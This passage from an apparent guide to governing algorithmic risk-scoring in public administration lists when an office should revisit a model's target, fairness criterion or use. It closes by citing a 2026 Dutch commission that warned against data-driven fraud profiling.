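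**When to reopen the value choices.** Retraining can fix a model that has become less accurate, but not a goal that people reject. The office should reconsider the target, the fairness criterion and whether to use a model at all in any of these situations:

- Staff keep overruling accurate predictions for the same reason, which suggests that they disagree with the target.
- Closing one gap repeatedly opens another, so somebody has to decide again which group should bear the errors.
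- The law changes, or the office wants to use the scores for a new purpose.
- The people affected object to the system's purpose rather than to its mistakes.
- Two years have passed since the last such discussion.

In May 2026, a Dutch state commission against discrimination and racism urged the government to stop profiling citizens through large-scale data analysis to detect fraud and crime, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). The commission warned that such profiling risks structural discrimination and undermines the rule of law.
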